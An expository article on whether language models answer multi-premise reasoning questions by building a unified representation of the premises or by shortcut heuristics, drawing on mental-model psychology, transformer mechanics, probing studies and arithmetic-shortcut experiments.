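# Whether language models reason from one unified representation of the premises or by shortcuts

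## What it means to combine premises into one representation

Users often give a language model several statements and then ask a question that no single statement answers. Current models get many such questions right, and researchers disagree about how. A model may combine the statements into one description of the situation. It may keep them separate and join the relevant ones when the question comes. Or it may rely on some feature of the wording that happens to correlate with the right answer. All three methods may produce the same answer, so it is hard to tell from a single question which one the model used.

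Premises are statements from which a reader has to draw a conclusion. Suppose four premises compare the heights of five people, in this order: Cal is taller than Dee, Ana is taller than Ben, Dee is taller than Eve, and Ben is taller than Cal. Together they give one ranking from tallest to shortest: Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve. No single premise gives the whole ranking, and because the premises are scrambled, nothing connects Ana and Ben to the other three until the last one. Someone then asks whether Ben is taller than Dee.

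A reasoner who has already lined up the five people can read the answer off the line. The line is a unified premise representation, meaning one internal state, or a linked set of states, that combines the information from all the premises and can be used to answer many questions. Researchers call building this representation while reading, before any question is asked, prospective composition.

Another reasoner stores four separate links and does nothing more until the question arrives. It then looks up "Ben is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than Dee" and joins them. This is composition on demand (retrospective composition in the literature). The answer is just as well founded, but this reasoner has never worked out other comparisons, such as how Ana compares with Eve.

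A model can also guess the answers from how the names are used. Five people make ten pairs, of which the premises state four and leave six to infer. Ana only ever appears as the taller person and Eve only ever as the shorter one, so the rule that Ana is always taller and Eve always shorter answers five of those six pairs without combining premises. Such a rule is a shortcut heuristic, meaning that it uses only part of the premises, or surface features of the text, and gives the right answer on many problems but not all. The rule doesn't cover the sixth pair, Ben and Dee, because each of them appears once as taller and once as shorter. A model could still guess that pair correctly from the alphabetical order of the names, which happens to run from tallest to shortest, or by always answering "yes". A careful tester would therefore shuffle the names and ask half of the questions the other way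 round.

### Mental models and formal rules

Psychologists argued about the same problem in people long before language models existed. Johnson-Laird recalls in *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010) that around 1980 psychologists believed reasoning depended on formal rules of inference, like those of logic. He gives the rule that would cover heights, which is that if one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. A reasoner using this rule finds two premises that fit it and derives a new sentence. Comparing Ben with Dee takes one application of the rule and comparing Ana with Eve takes three, and the reasoner never needs a picture of all five people.

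The alternative is that people reason by imagining the situation. The overview *What are mental models?* traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1896 that a reasoner forms a diagram of what the premises assert and notices relations in it that the premises didn't state. In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events, but he still thought that reasoning relied on verbal rules. Philip Johnson-Laird made mental models into a theory of reasoning in a 1983 book. On that theory, people don't need a rule for "taller than". Someone who pictures Ben above Cal and Cal above Dee has already placed Ben above Dee, so transitivity (the property that the rule states) follows from what the words mean. Knauff et al. (1998) describe the common core of all such accounts as a process that first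 generates "unified mental representations of the given premises" and then, if the premises are ambiguous, generates and inspects alternatives.

The two theories make different predictions about which problems are hard. Suppose that the last premise read "Ben is taller than Dee" instead of "Ben is taller than Cal". Cal could then stand above Ana, between Ana and Ben, or below Ben, and a person who reasons with models would have to keep three arrangements in mind. For a person who applies rules, the difficulty depends on the number of steps in the derivation, whatever the number of arrangements. Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird ran a comparison of this type in 1989 with objects laid out in space. *Memory for mental models of spatial descriptions* (Payne, 1993) reports that the number of possible layouts predicted how hard people found the problems, and the logical form of the descriptions did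 not. However, *Mental Model Theory versus the Inference Rule Approach in relational reasoning* argues that comparing problems that have one layout with problems that have several has not produced a conclusive case for discarding rules.

Besides models and rules, Johnson-Laird (1999), in *Deductive Reasoning*, counted a third main kind of theory, that people rely on factual knowledge. Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, lists several more theories for syllogisms (arguments of the form "all A are B, some B are C"), including Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford's proposal that simple probabilistic heuristics account for much of what people answer. That proposal is a human counterpart of the shortcut view of language models.

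The correspondence with language models is loose in one respect. Psychologists disagree largely about format, specifically whether the mind holds something like a diagram or something like a list of sentences. But a rule-follower could also combine premises in advance without a diagram, by applying the rule to every pair while reading and storing all six conclusions as sentences. For language models, it matters more when the premises are combined and how many questions the result can help answer.

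### What people remember of what they were told

The classic evidence that people combine what they hear comes from a memory experiment that John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks published in 1972. As *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) describes it, some participants heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Others heard the same sentence with the turtles beside the log. Both groups then took a recognition test that included the sentence they had heard with one pronoun changed, so that the fish swam beneath "it" (the log) instead of "them" (the turtles).

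Participants who were told the turtles sat on the log often claimed to have heard the new sentence, while those who were told the turtles sat beside it rarely did. The situation described can explain this difference, but the wording cannot, because it changed in the same way in both cases. A fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log, whereas a fish that swims under turtles beside a log need not. Zwaan and Radvansky take people's false recognition of a sentence they had only inferred as a sign that they had stored the described scene and consulted it during the test.

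This is good evidence that memory goes beyond the sentence, but it does not show what the height example requires, because the turtle material is a single sentence and listeners did not have to combine scattered premises. Payne adds, following the original paper, that the result leaves the form of the representation open. The representation must contain information that the sentence did not state, but it may or may not resemble a picture. The result also does not settle when listeners made the inference. A listener who remembered only the sentence could have composed on demand, noticing that the test item followed and mistaking that for familiarity.

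A later experiment by Kannan Mani and Johnson-Laird comes closer, and its memory test was certainly a surprise. According to Payne, participants read four sentences about the layout of five objects (the bookshelf is to the left of the chair, and so on) and judged whether a diagram matched. They then had to rank four descriptions by how closely each resembled one they had read. These were the original, one that described the same layout in different sentences, and two that described other layouts. Participants ranked both correct descriptions above both wrong ones 88 per cent of the time when the original sentences had allowed only one layout, against 58 per cent when they had allowed more than one. But participants were better at recognising the exact wording when more than one layout was possible, ranking the original above the reworded version 88 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent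 when only one was possible. Mani and Johnson-Laird concluded that people remember the layout if the sentences allow only one, and otherwise remember the sentences.

Payne ran three experiments with the same design and failed to reproduce this crossover in any of them. He attributes his results to people remembering the steps they took to build the model. This fits his finding that recognition was worse when he changed the order of the sentences between reading and test.

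Attempts to replicate the turtle result have also had mixed outcomes. Jahn (2004) could replicate it only after signalling to participants that the spatial relations mattered causally. FORRT's *Sentence memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2025 Bulgarian attempt that found no significant effect, and classes the outcome as uninformative. People can build a scene from sentences, but whether they do seems to depend on whether they have a reason to. Mani and Johnson-Laird's participants had a reason, because they knew they would be shown a diagram.

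### How a transformer holds the premises

Nearly all the language models in this debate are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass upward through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises every vector, partly by calculation on that vector alone and partly by attention, which mixes in information from other tokens. In the upper layers, the vector at "Cal" in the fourth premise can therefore carry, along with the name, the information that Ben is taller and, by way of the first premise, something about Dee.

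Attention works by matching. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into positive proportions that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. For the token at position t the result is

output(t) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ,

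where v stands for a value and a for its proportion. The sum stops at t, so no token draws on anything to its right. The model keeps the keys and values of everything it has read, and this store is its key-value memory. Whatever a later token retrieves about the premises, it retrieves from there. Each layer can use only what the layers below have already computed, which means that a chain of dependent steps takes up several layers, and the number of layers is fixed.

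Information in the prompt differs from knowledge in the weights, which are the numbers set by training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. A model can rank Everest above Mont Blanc in height because its training text included that fact. No training text covers how this Ben compares with this Dee, so the weights can supply the meaning of "taller", but the facts have to come from the four premises. Experimenters use invented people or arbitrary objects for this reason.

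Researchers can also examine a model's internal vectors. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from those vectors, such as a person's rank in the order. An intervention changes the vectors to test whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) explain that researchers want both because a successful probe indicates that information is present, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

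A third source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token of this text is added to the key-value memory, so a model that has written "Ben is taller than Cal, who is taller than Dee" can use that sentence in later steps, and each new token gets another pass through all the layers. In *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) had annotators label 300 such texts by five small and mid-sized models of the Llama 2 generation, all on logic puzzles about coloured marbles. The models often linked conditional statements in a chain, or made an assumption about one marble and worked out what followed. They never built a single diagram of all the possibilities, although an earlier study had found that to be people's most frequent method. Mondorf and Plank suspect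 that the difference arose because the human participants had pencil and paper. The models are also several generations old, and the reasoning a model writes may differ from what its vectors represent. One of the models, Zephyr-7B, gave the correct answer in 45 per cent of its responses but reasoned soundly in only 25 per cent.

### Why the place of the question matters

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at the premises don't depend on anything that follows them. If the question comes last, the model encodes all four premises without any information about it. The model then uses the same stored premise states to answer "Is Ben taller than Dee?", "Who is in the middle?" or "How many people are shorter than Ben?" An unexpected follow-up question, one about the same premises that the first question gave no reason to prepare for, can therefore help to show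 what those states contain. The follow-up is less informative if the model wrote out the whole order in its first answer, because the model can then draw on that text.

The same fact limits where a unified representation could be. Ben has not yet appeared when the model reads the first premise, "Cal is taller than Dee", so the vectors at that premise can never contain information about him. The two halves of the order connect only at the final word of the fourth premise, so the complete order can be represented only there or later. The model may instead leave the four links separate and join them in the question's vectors. A correct answer to a question placed last is therefore compatible with the model combining the premises before it reads the question or while it processes it.

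When the question comes before the premises, a model can encode each premise to suit it. After reading "Is Ben taller than Dee?", for example, the model can attend to Ben, Cal and Dee and ignore Ana and Eve. A correct answer then reveals little about whether the stored states could be used to answer any other question. Weaker hints at the top of the prompt, such as an instruction announcing a quiz about heights or a few solved examples, can also shape how the model encodes the premises, much as expecting a diagram gave Mani and Johnson-Laird's participants a reason to work out the layout.

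### Two senses of "unified"

A "unified" representation can mean either of two things. One is that the model treats Cal in the first premise and Cal in the fourth as the same person. This is easy when the name is repeated, but harder in ordinary prose. Zwaan and Radvansky use a passage about the American politician Lamar Alexander, who appears by name, then as "the former Tennessee governor", then as "he", and finally as a moderate candidate with new ideas. A reader who understands the passage creates one mental entry for Alexander and attaches each new fact to it.

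The other meaning is that the representation already contains the unstated conclusions. A reader could have one entry for each of the five people, correctly linked (Cal is taller than Dee and shorter than Ben), and still never have compared Ben with Dee. To have the conclusions ready, the reader would need either the six missing comparisons or, more compactly, a rank for each person. With ranks, the reader can also see directly who stands in the middle, which would take some work to figure out from a list of comparisons.

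Zwaan and Radvansky borrow a story in which two Danish fishmongers exchange blows. One of them, Anders, has a cousin in prison. His wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence connects to the one before, and it is clear enough who is who, but together the sentences don't describe one situation.

Experiments on language models can separate the two senses, and the difference affects what a given finding supports. Composition on demand requires matching the Cal in one premise with the Cal in another, but the conclusion about Ben and Dee need not exist before the question is asked. A model that stored accurate entries for five people and the four links between them would pass any test of who is who, yet it would still have to do all of its inference after the question arrived.

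## The view that models build an integrated model of what they are told

On one view, a language model keeps an internal record of the situation that a text describes, updates it as it reads, and uses it when it writes. For the height premises, the record would be the ranking of the five people. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early experimental case for this view in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They argued that models trained only on text learn to represent the people and things a text mentions and the current state of each. Other researchers, including Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, had argued that such models cannot represent meaning at all because they have no contact with anything outside language. Li, Nye and Andreas gave only a limited reply to this argument, since they called the representations approximate and error-prone and tested them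 only in very simple settings.

### Two conditions for an internal model

People use "world model" in many ways, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed criteria that an experiment can check. (Kenneth Li is not the Belinda Li of the 2021 paper.) The two main conditions are that a simple function can recover the relevant facts from the network's internal states, and that those states contribute causally to the output. They illustrate both with a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at one made the network write positive text, and fixing it at zero made it write negative text.

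In symbols, let w be a situation, α(w) the text that describes it, f₁ the part of the network that turns the text into internal states, and φ(w) a simplified description of the situation. The network contains a model of the situation if some simple function g satisfies

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for the situations under study, at least to a good approximation. In the height example, w is an arrangement of five people, α(w) is the scrambled premises, φ(w) is each person's rank, and g is a probe. Researchers usually make g linear, meaning that it only weights and adds the numbers in a vector. A more powerful g might compute the ranks itself from four stored links, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

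The causal condition concerns f₂, the rest of the network, which turns internal states z into an output. Let h pick out the aspect of the output that matters, such as whether the answer is yes. There must then be a function ψ such that

h(f₂(z)) = ψ(g(z)),

so that the ranks which g reads from z settle the answer. If an experimenter exchanges Ben's rank and Dee's rank in z, the answer to "Is Ben taller than Dee?" should change from yes to no. Without this condition, a probe might find information that the network never uses, much as a decoder might recover a word from the ripples that block letters make when they fall into a pond, to use an analogy from Millière and Buckner.

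To rule out trivial cases, the facts must also not be just as easy to read from the input. A linear function of the height premises can count how often each person appears as the taller one and subtract how often they appear as the shorter one. Ana then scores 1, Eve scores −1 and the other three score 0. A probe that tells Ben from Dee, who both score 0, has therefore found something the model had to work out, whereas a probe that only tells Ana from Eve has not. The output must not already contain the facts either, since a model trained to print everyone's rank would be expected to have ranks inside it.

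Under this definition, correct answers do not count as evidence of an internal model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. The definition also doesn't require the internal model to form at a particular time. A ranking that forms only after the language model has read the question could meet every condition, so a study can establish that an internal model exists without establishing that the language model combined the premises before reading the question.

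### Beakers and text adventures

BART and T5, the models in the 2021 study, each have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Tokens in the encoder can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the encoder's representation of a word near the start of the input can include information about what happens at the end.

Li, Nye and Andreas trained both models further on two kinds of text. An Alchemy text lists the amount and colour of the liquid in several beakers, then gives a series of instructions to drain, pour or mix it. In TextWorld, a simulated text adventure, a player explores a room, opens containers and picks things up. The models only had to predict how the text would continue, but a reader has to combine statements to follow what is going on. For example, if a beaker starts with four units of red and someone drains three, the reader has to work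 out, without being told, that one unit remains.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to read the final situation from its vectors. They compared this probe with one trained on a network with random weights and with two guessing rules that used no network. The table shows the percentage of correct readings for T5, both for single items (a beaker, or an object or pair of objects) and for whole situations.

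| | Alchemy, single items | Alchemy, whole situations | TextWorld, single items | TextWorld, whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The evidence is much stronger for TextWorld than for Alchemy, where the probe on T5 beat the probe on random weights by only about 11 points per beaker and rarely got every beaker right. Most of the ability seems to come from general pretraining. Probes on a T5 that had not been trained on either domain still reached 74.1 per cent accuracy on beakers and 94.3 per cent on TextWorld items, while probes on networks trained only on the domain text reached at most 62.8 and 81.2 per cent.

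For the causal test, the researchers wrote pairs of Alchemy texts with the same starting amounts. One text ended by emptying the first beaker, and the other by emptying the second. They encoded both texts, then replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker's opening description with the corresponding vectors from the other text. No single text had produced this mixed encoding. But if the vectors record what each beaker holds, both beakers should now be represented as empty, and the decoder should avoid instructions that drain, pour or mix either of them.

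Given the mixed encoding, T5 wrote an instruction consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4 per cent of the time, and BART did so 57.7 per cent of the time. Given the unmixed encodings, T5 did so only 29 to 38 per cent of the time and BART 16 to 20 per cent. The mixed encoding was still less reliable than a real text. When a real text had emptied one beaker, both models wrote instructions consistent with that beaker being empty in 87 to 96 per cent of cases.

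This is good evidence that the encoder combines statements as it processes them. The researchers moved the vectors of words that describe the second beaker as holding liquid, but left the sentence about draining it in the other text. The decoder could treat the beaker as empty only because the encoder had already added the effect of the draining to those vectors.

However, this combines only two statements about a single beaker, whereas comparing Ben with Dee combines statements about different people. In Alchemy, the probe could also read a beaker's contents only from the words about that beaker, and did hardly better than guessing from the description of another. This suggests a separate record for each beaker more than one integrated model. The TextWorld result is less clear, because reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered the probe's score by only one to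 three points.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite the study as an example of a "local" world model, because there is no evidence that the record explains the model's behaviour outside the domain it was tuned on. They add that a probe that beats chance but is often wrong is compatible with a mixture of world model and heuristics. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello seems to be such a mixture. Its internal states encode the board position, but later studies found that it also relies on brittle heuristics.

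### Relations computed before the question

School maths problems come closer to the height example, because they contain chains of relations between different things and end in a question. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated such problems by computer and trained small GPT-2-type models only on these. Each sentence defines one quantity in terms of others (for example, the number of backpacks in one classroom is five more than the number in another), and the sentences appear in random order. "Depends on" is transitive, like "taller than", so a problem implies many dependencies that no sentence states.

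The standard model had 12 layers and solved about 99 per cent of problems like those in its training. It learned from worked solutions that contained only the steps needed for the answer, so training did not require it to work out how the remaining quantities were related.

A probe applied after the problem and before the question could nevertheless predict whether one quantity depended on another. It was right for at least 98.5 per cent of the dependent pairs and at least 98.5 per cent of the others, while always guessing "not dependent" would have been right for 83 per cent of all pairs. The probe was just as accurate for quantities that were not needed to answer the question. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model computes all the dependencies internally before it reads the question. If so, this is the most direct evidence for composition in advance.

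The model may have combined the information in the problem's sentences only when the probe gave it the names of two quantities. A probe for dependency has to know which two quantities to compare, so the researchers cut the text off at the end of the problem, appended their names, ran the result through the frozen network and read the last layer at the end of the names. (They also let the probe's training adjust the network's input vectors slightly.) The names pass through all 12 layers, and every layer can attend to the stored sentences, so the model could have worked out the dependency at that point. The comparison with a randomly initialised network indicates that the ability comes from pretraining, but it cannot show when the model combines the information.

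Another result from the same study suggests that the model combines at least some of the premises after it reads the question. Ye and colleagues probed each layer of a 20-layer model for whether a given quantity was necessary for the answer. Probes on early layers worked well for quantities close to the one in the question, but only probes on deeper layers worked for distant ones. They interpret this as the model tracing dependencies back from the question, layer by layer. If the model had already stored every dependency, it should have been able to look up the distant ones in as few layers as the near ones.

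The researchers did not intervene on the internal states, so the study addresses only the first of the two conditions. They did find that the probe's errors correlated with the models' behaviour. When a model's solution included an unnecessary quantity, the probe had often misclassified that quantity as necessary before the model wrote anything. Its accuracy on those quantities was below 50 per cent, compared with roughly 90 per cent or more overall. The models were also trained on only one kind of problem and had to begin a minimal solution straight after the question, which favours working out in advance what is needed more than ordinary text does.

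### From neighbouring pairs to a line of ranks

The height premises mention only neighbours in the order. A network could extend them to distant pairs by giving each item a single number, its rank, and placing A above B whenever

rank(A) > rank(B).

Transitivity then needs no separate rule, because numbers already have an order. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu et al., 2025) explains how linear regression, which fits outputs as weighted sums of inputs, can produce such ranks. Suppose a network scores a pair of items, A and B, by adding a weighted sum of A's features to a weighted sum of B's. The target is +1 when A ranks higher and −1 when it ranks lower. Swapping the items reverses the target's sign, so the simplest fit uses the same weights for both items but with opposite signs. The score is then rank(A) − rank(B), where an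 item's rank is the weighted sum of its features.

To fit the four height premises, each person's rank has to exceed the next person's by 1, as with ranks of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Ben's rank minus Dee's is then 2, although no premise compares them, and Ana's minus Eve's is 4. Distant pairs therefore get the clearest scores. This matches what psychologists call the symbolic distance effect, in which people and animals tend to find two items easier to compare when more steps separate them in an order. A reasoner who joined links one at a time should instead find distant pairs harder.

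Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gives a related argument for why training should favour a line. Developers often train networks with weight decay, a pressure that keeps the weights small. Suppose that the network compares items along one fixed direction, and that item i has the vector hᵢ and the score sᵢ along that direction. Training on neighbours requires

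sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

for some margin γ, while weight decay minimises the sum of the squared lengths ‖hᵢ‖². Any part of a vector that points away from the shared direction adds length without helping the comparison, so it shrinks to zero. A gap wider than γ also adds length, so it shrinks to γ. With N items numbered from 0, the result is

sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2),

which for five people and a margin of 1 gives the same evenly spaced values from −2 to 2. The proof assumes from the outset that the network compares items along a single direction. It explains why items line up under that assumption, but not why a network would compare them that way to begin with.

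Singh's experiments suggest that small networks build an integrated model of what they are told. He trained one-layer transformers with about 50,000 weights on hidden orders of 10, 15 or 20 items, using only neighbouring pairs, and tested them on all the other pairs. For 15 items, there were 14 training pairs and 91 test pairs. Singh describes accuracy on the held-out pairs as at ceiling at the best point in training. For the 15-item order, the items' positions along the main axis of variation correlated at 0.96 with their true ranks, and the model's confidence grew with symbolic distance. The gaps between positions were wider at both ends of the line. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour to be separated from, although his proof assigns end items the same gaps as the rest.

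Singh used held-out accuracy to choose when in training to analyse the networks, so these figures show them at their most favourable. Both the line and held-out accuracy deteriorated with further training. He made no interventions, so he does not claim that the line causes the answers.

Geerts and colleagues found a similar pattern in a two-layer transformer that learned an order of seven handwritten characters. It was trained on the six neighbouring pairs and tested on the other 15. The model performed above chance at every distance and did better on pairs that were further apart in the order and on pairs that included the first or last character.

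### An order learned in training or met in a prompt

In both of these experiments, the order stayed the same throughout training. Training repeated each neighbouring pair many times and adjusted the network's weights until the items lined up. A model's weights don't change when it reads "Ben is taller than Cal" once in a prompt, so a line of ranks in the weights is weak evidence that models line up people they have just read about. This objection is serious for the rank mechanism, but it does not affect the beakers or the maths problems, where the facts came from the text the model was given.

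Singh also examined a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. He found partial lines for digits (a correlation of about 0.81 with their order) and weaker ones for months (0.41), which form a cycle and so do not fit a line well. The same objection applies here, because he presented each word on its own and the order can only have come from pretraining. The directions for digits, months and size adjectives were nearly at right angles to one another, so he found no general-purpose line on which the model might place five new people.

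Geerts and colleagues tested how much the source of the order matters. They trained the same type of small transformer on sequences that each had a new random order, with all six neighbouring pairs stated in the context. The training questions were again only about neighbours, and the model learned to find the stated pair and copy its label. It performed at chance on test questions about two inner items that were not neighbours. It did better when the question included an end item, where the shortcut of always answering that Ana is taller works.

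The best reply to the objection is that a model can store a method for building the line in its weights and take the order from the prompt. Geerts and colleagues provide the main evidence for this too. They trained another model only on linear regression. Each sequence contained input-output examples generated by a new random linear rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the context. They then gave it the ordering task without further training, and it ordered non-neighbouring items from the pairs in the context. Its accuracy rose with symbolic distance, its internal states arranged the pairs by distance, and they found no sign of the copying mechanism.

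The model also learned to answer questions about non-neighbouring pairs in new orders when the researchers included such pairs in training. Its accuracy did not rise with the distance between items, though, so it may not have used ranks. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), transformers also trained on distant pairs, in nine-item orders that the context gave only as shuffled neighbouring pairs. Questions never involved the two end items, which blocks the shortcut. However, the question appeared both before and after the premises, so the experiment cannot show whether the models combined the premises before seeing the question.

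A transformer can therefore build ranks from premises it is given once. It is less certain that large language models do so. Geerts and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains enough ordering and regression-like material to teach them, and they looked for signs of this in models including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. They gave the models comparisons among 20 items and asked them to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle. Every model except the smallest did better with the line, especially when it could not get the order from real-world knowledge. But the instruction itself supplies the idea of a line, and a circle is a misleading hint, so the result is little evidence of what models do without either.

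Interventions on larger models show that an order given in the prompt can override one learned in pretraining. *Context Is King* (2026) used prompts whose order conflicted with the familiar one, and replaced the model's internal state for one item with its state for another. When the models reasoned step by step, the final answer changed to the next item in the prompt's order at a rate of 1.00, and to the next item in the familiar order at a rate of at most 0.14. However, finding the next item requires only one link, so a model could pass this test without representing the whole order.

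In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave pretrained open models problems that required joining two premises about three entities. They found that the models bound the names to roles in one shared structure, in which the entity common to both premises had a single role. This supports the idea that models keep an integrated record of which entity is which. But the models stored the relationships mainly as pairwise links and joined them when a question required it, which counts against the idea that they combine relationships in advance.

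## The view that models answer by shortcuts

A model that stores the four height premises as separate links may rarely need to combine them. Suppose it has no order of the five people and uses only two rules. The first is a shortcut, which is to always answer that Ana is taller, because she appears only as the taller person, and that Eve is shorter, because she appears only as the shorter one. This settles seven of the ten pairs. The second rule is to look for the pair among the premises, which settles Ben and Cal as well as Cal and Dee. If the model guesses on the remaining pair, Ben and Dee, it will be right half the time, so its expected score over all ten pairs is 95 per cent.

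With n people in a line, the first rule settles 2n − 3 pairs and the second adds n − 3. Together they settle 3n − 6 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a model that guesses the rest can expect to score

1/2 + 3(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)).

| People | Pairs | Pairs the two rules settle | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 95% |
| 9 | 36 | 21 | 79% |
| 20 | 190 | 54 | 64% |

A test with four people therefore cannot show whether a model combines premises, and a model could score 79 per cent on a test with nine people without combining any.

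The two rules can also produce the symbolic distance effect, which would otherwise suggest that a model has placed the items on a line. With nine people, the expected score is 64 per cent on pairs two steps apart, 75 per cent at five steps and 100 per cent at seven, because a larger share of the distant pairs includes someone at an end of the line. Testers can prevent this by asking only about pairs of people who are neither neighbours nor at an end. The expected score is then 50 per cent at every distance.

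On the shortcut view, much of what looks like reasoning in language models works this way. The view is compatible with high scores, but it predicts that accuracy will fall sharply on problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, even if those problems take no more steps than the ones the model gets right.

### Chaining numbers instead of tracking variables

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on arithmetic in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. "Implicit" reasoning here means answering without writing out any steps.

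Suppose the premises are m = 16 − 5 and z = 30 − m, and the task is to find z. The right answer is 30 − 11 = 19. A model that ignores m and chains the numbers in the order they appear gets 16 − 5 − 30 = −19. If the second premise had been z = m − 30, the same chain would have been correct. The shortcut works as long as no variable is subtracted.

The reason is easier to see in general form. Every step after the first takes the previous result and a new number, each with a sign:

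vₖ = σₖvₖ₋₁ + τₖnₖ,

where σₖ and τₖ are +1 or −1. If every σ is +1, the answer is v₁ + τ₂n₂ + τ₃n₃ + …, a plain sum that a model can add up in any order without knowing which premise depends on which. When some σₖ is −1, it reverses the sign of everything before step k. The model then has to know which steps those were, and if the premises are scrambled it can only find out by following the variables.

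Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type network on problems of up to five steps, with all arithmetic done modulo 23, so a random guess is right about 4 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, the premises always came in the order of the calculation. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on new problems of up to five steps. On problems longer than any in its training, it reached 99 per cent at six steps and nearly 90 per cent at seven.

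To find out how, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the network on one problem, replaced some internal states with those from a slightly different problem, and measured how far the score of the correct answer dropped. The states that mattered were at the end of each step, in higher layers for later steps. The researchers then changed the numbers in the first two steps, sometimes keeping the second result the same. For example, a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5 became a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, which leaves d at 15. Exchanging the states just after the second step had little effect when d stayed the same but a large effect when it changed. Those states therefore held the value of d and not merely the numbers that produced it.

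This network did combine the premises in advance, computing each result as it read. But its training made this easy because each step always used the previous step's result, so the network never had to identify which premise a variable came from.

In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues shuffled the premises during training, as in the height example. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40 per cent. The average conceals a much bigger difference, which appears when the problems are sorted by how many variables they subtract. These are the percentages of correct answers when the premises came in random order:

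| Variables subtracted | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step problems | 100 | 73 | 26 | – | – |
| Four-step problems | 100 | 23 | 8 | 8 | – |
| Five-step problems | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

All the problems in a row take the same number of steps, so the length of the calculation cannot explain the drop. The results of the network from the first experiment, which had learned to go step by step, varied only slightly when the researchers sorted its answers the same way. The order of the premises at test time also made little difference to the second network, as expected if it was adding up signed numbers. Lin and colleagues call the failure the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight".

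Activation patching supported this explanation. In a larger pretrained GPT-2 further trained on shuffled problems, only the states at the numbers and at the output affected the answer when no variable was subtracted. When a variable was subtracted, the state at that variable also affected the answer. So the network seems to have chained the numbers when that was enough and tried to track the variable when it wasn't enough.

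The paper's title claims more than these results support. Even the small network got every kind of two-step problem right, including the quarter that subtract a variable. Other networks did much better than it did on longer problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model that the researchers trained further on the same task, still got 61 per cent of five-step problems right when all four variables were subtracted and the premises were in random order. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure to overcome the difficulty, and accuracy did fall from 100 per cent. But chaining numbers cannot produce 61 per cent accuracy on such problems, where guessing would give 4 per cent. More training data also helped a pretrained GPT-2, which reached 44 per cent on the hardest problems after training on 500,000 five-step templates.

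They also tested four large language models from 2024, telling them to answer three-step problems without showing any working. GPT-4o fell from nearly 100 per cent when no variable was subtracted to about 30 per cent when two were. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The shortcut would produce this pattern, but the researchers inferred the method from the errors alone, without examining the models' internal states. The result also applies only to immediate answers, because a model that writes "m = 11" first has only a single subtraction left to do.

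### What more layers change

A network might use a shortcut because it has too few layers to work through all the steps. Vompa and Tammet (2026) investigated this in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* by training small networks on logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and the network has to decide whether a given conclusion follows.

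Random problems of this type contain hints about the answer. Whether the conclusion follows correlates at 0.43 with how often it appears in the problem and at 0.28 with the number of rules. To remove these hints, Vompa and Tammet made a small change to each problem that flipped the right answer but kept the counts nearly the same. In the combined training data, the two correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.02.

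Removing the hints alone did not improve direct answers on problems of moderate size (an average change of −0.6 percentage points, with a wide margin of error). It helped only when the researchers also trained the networks to write out the steps of the proof, and then by about 7 points. Training on the proof steps was the most effective change they made, adding about 19 points to direct answers. The researchers suggest that a network with no shortcut and no example of the steps has nothing to learn from.

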